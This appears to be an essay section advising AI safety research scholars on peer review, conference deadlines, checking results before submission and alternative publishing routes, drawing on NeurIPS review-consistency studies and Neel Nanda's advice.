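### Writing for reviewers

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda himself warns that aiming for acceptance from the start can lead to "warped thinking". Researchers may choose questions because they look good, or collect evidence that reviewers will like instead of evidence that would better establish the truth.

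Nanda calls peer review "notoriously terrible for seeking truth" and thinks reviewers favour work that feels new and shiny but doesn't challenge their beliefs. The demand for novelty can make an ambitious, shaky claim more attractive than a simple, solid one. If someone has already published a weak case for a claim, making the case properly may seem less exciting, even though other researchers could build on the result with confidence. He also regrets that papers leave out much of what a team learned, such as what it misunderstood for months, and likes to put this in the first appendix or an accompanying blog post.

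Some of what reviewers like is good practice, though. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or other supporting material, compared with 33% of those without. Nanda recommends sharing code anyway. The results for clear writing were mixed. In 2024 and 2025, papers with better readability scores did slightly worse, but papers with shorter sentences did better. These are only correlations, and the ones for style are weak.

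Nanda's remedy is to leave the conference packaging until the end. This works only if scholars can ignore the conference before then. They may find that harder than he does, because they know when the next deadline is and that a first paper or two could help them get a job.

### What acceptance measures

The best evidence on how much luck affects review decisions comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which repeated a smaller one from 2014. The conference sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). This showed how often a different set of reviewers would have reached a different decision.

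The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers compared, or 23%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed often even by chance. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

*The Review Lottery* (Feilian Huang, 2026) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists. Each committee therefore rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, so acceptance does carry some information.

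Huang also used public review scores to estimate that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on roughly 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend over time. When Huang checked the method against the NeurIPS experiment, it tended to overestimate how consistent reviewers were.

The NeurIPS experiment measured how often committees disagreed, which doesn't prove Nanda's claim that reviewers have biases, such as a taste for shiny work. A bias that all reviewers shared would make them agree more. For the same reason, more agreement wouldn't have shown that they were picking the deeper papers.

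In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) came closer to testing whether reviewers can recognise important work. They revisited the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later and found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Reviewers may therefore be better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations measure influence, and a shallow paper can be very influential.

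All this makes a stream's acceptance rate a poor measure of its depth, especially with four main papers per cohort, and complicates the case for long extensions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates peer review based on the two NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, a paper that belonged between the top 10% and the top 25% of submissions was accepted 51% of the time. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would raise its chances to 88%.

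Scholars with a full year's extension could therefore publish more often simply because they got more tries. Bengio also complained that people resubmit a rejected paper and "draw a new sample of reviewers". The team may also improve the paper between submissions, and a publication count can't show whether better work or more tries led to acceptance.

### Is a month enough to check the work?

Nanda would object to calling the last month polish, because it includes checking results and looking for flaws in one's own claims. A pair that follows his advice should finish the month with better evidence and a better-written paper.

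Whether there is time for all of this depends on the size of the paper. The largest paper Nanda recommends has nine key experiments, three for each of three claims. If a pair spends the first two weeks checking and the last two writing, they have 20 working days between them for checking, or just over two days per experiment. A paper with one claim and three experiments would leave nearly seven days for each. The smaller paper looks manageable, but the larger one is manageable only if almost every result holds up.

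AI tools can do some of the checking. Before its 2026 deadline, the theoretical computer science conference STOC offered authors feedback from a tool built on Google's Gemini model, partly to help them find technical mistakes, according to STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*. Coding agents could presumably also help a pair reimplement an experiment. Deciding which alternative explanation to worry about is harder to delegate, and it depends more on research taste than any other part of the month.

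Nanda calls it "totally fine and normal" for a team to return to understanding or even exploration at this point. That is fine for the science, but a team that has to go back to exploring will almost certainly miss the deadline, because the month is too short to start again.

### When a result breaks two weeks before the deadline

Nanda's posts don't give a rule for this situation, but his advice on evidence suggests that the pair should first find out whether the original experiment or the new check is at fault. They should then decide whether the paper still has a claim worth making without that result.

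When a broad claim fails, a smaller one sometimes holds. Nanda distinguishes between claiming that something is generally true and claiming to have found at least one example of it. A pair whose result holds in one model but fails in two others might still have a useful paper, as long as they state this plainly and don't bury the failures in an appendix. Two weeks could be enough to rewrite the paper around the smaller claim.

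If the main claim depended on the broken result, the pair should miss the deadline. Nanda describes ignoring inconvenient results as one of the main traps in looking for a good story, and the temptation must be strongest when the paper is nearly finished. If they submitted anyway and hoped to repair the paper during review, they would be asking reviewers to assess work they no longer believed. They could withdraw it later, as happened with about a quarter of the papers in Huang's ICLR 2025 data, but they would already have wasted the reviewers' time.

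Now that the extension is longer, scholars usually have time to wait for the next deadline. A workshop without proceedings might accept the partial result in the meantime.

Older data suggest that delaying a paper needn't hurt its chances. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline did better than newer ones in each of four years. They suspected that many of the older papers had been rejected before. Those papers may have done better because authors give up on weaker papers after a rejection. The field has also sped up, and *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that after a first rejection, a paper is now often no longer novel enough for another conference to accept.

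### Publishing without a deadline

Lee proposed sending more papers to journals with rolling submission. Researchers would then have to decide for themselves when their work was done, and could submit it right away. Lee disliked using conference deadlines as a "forcing function to start and finish work", and preferred to treat them as a reason to write up part of something larger.

This suits an experienced researcher better than a new scholar, who may not be able to tell when a project is finished. A mentor could set an internal deadline, but a pair can move it, and the 2024 extension scholars who struggled with motivation might well have done so.

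Journals have become a little more attractive since Lee wrote. Bengio proposed that researchers submit to a fast journal first and that conferences choose from the papers it accepted. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML now run a modest version of this. According to ICLR, researchers with recent papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* can ask to present them at one of the three conferences. Papers from *Transactions* also need a special certification from the journal.

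The conference doesn't review the paper again, and it accepts every eligible request until it has filled 150 places. Authors generally get a poster, but the paper doesn't appear in the conference proceedings. They also can't use the track for an extended version of a paper they have already published at a conference. A scholar would get the audience and a journal publication, but couldn't list an ICLR publication on their CV.

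AI safety researchers on LessWrong have argued for years over whether publishing in academic venues is worth the effort. Supporters say that a paper reaches experts who would never read the forum, and that writing for strangers exposes work that is muddled or has already been done. They also say it gives newcomers a record that outsiders will take seriously. Opponents reply that people can explain their ideas to outsiders in a blog post in far less time. Some think that aiming for conferences could halve the useful research certain people do, or reduce it even more if it changes what they work on. Several people on both sides see an arXiv preprint as a reasonable compromise.

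Nanda says the format of a write-up doesn't really matter as long as it presents strong evidence clearly, though he much prefers writing blog posts to papers. His scholars can do both, and some have. A blog post is the better place for an unfinished idea, and the month of checking is worth doing for either format.

MATS has created its Residency for what it calls "foundational questions that take years, not weeks, to pay off". It will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months and doesn't require a long publication record. MATS says residents can take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

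Most of Nanda's scholars couldn't go straight into the Residency, which is for experienced researchers. One of its three tracks explicitly excludes people who are new to research. But his stream could borrow a requirement from its application. Applicants who want to found a new research agenda or organisation must say what they will test in their first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop. A pair of scholars could write down something similar at the start of the research phase, then use their findings to decide when to stop, with the conference deadline as a fallback.

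### What does a paper show if AI can write it?

The case for giving up some depth to get a paper accepted depends partly on how much the paper helps a researcher's career, which may be changing. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026), the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes giving a coding agent a few starting papers and a general outline of how research works. After a few hours on a machine with GPUs, the agent could produce a plausible workshop submission. Other people's more elaborate systems have written papers that reputable conferences accepted.

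Raffel links this to the surge in submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 21,575 the year before, while Raffel puts the 2026 total at around 40,000. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which takes submissions on a rolling basis, has responded by limiting how many papers each author can submit per year.

Acceptance used to be a noisy but somewhat useful sign that a paper would matter, and Raffel worries that this sign will disappear. One of his suggestions is a conference with no submissions, where a committee invites people whose work from the past year or so has turned out to be important. That would remove the deadline and much of the reason to write for reviewers, but it would do little for a scholar who needs a job in three months.

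If a coding agent can produce a plausible paper, good prose and tidy figures are weaker evidence of a scholar's ability. A mentor who has watched a scholar find a flaw in their own result has evidence that a reader of the paper may not. MATS already makes room for such evidence in its Residency application. It asks for two referees who can speak directly to the quality of an applicant's work, allows applicants to use AI if they disclose it, and says it is assessing their "own reasoning and judgment". If other employers and funders also accept such evidence, missing a deadline to fix a broken result may hurt a scholar less than it would have a few years ago.
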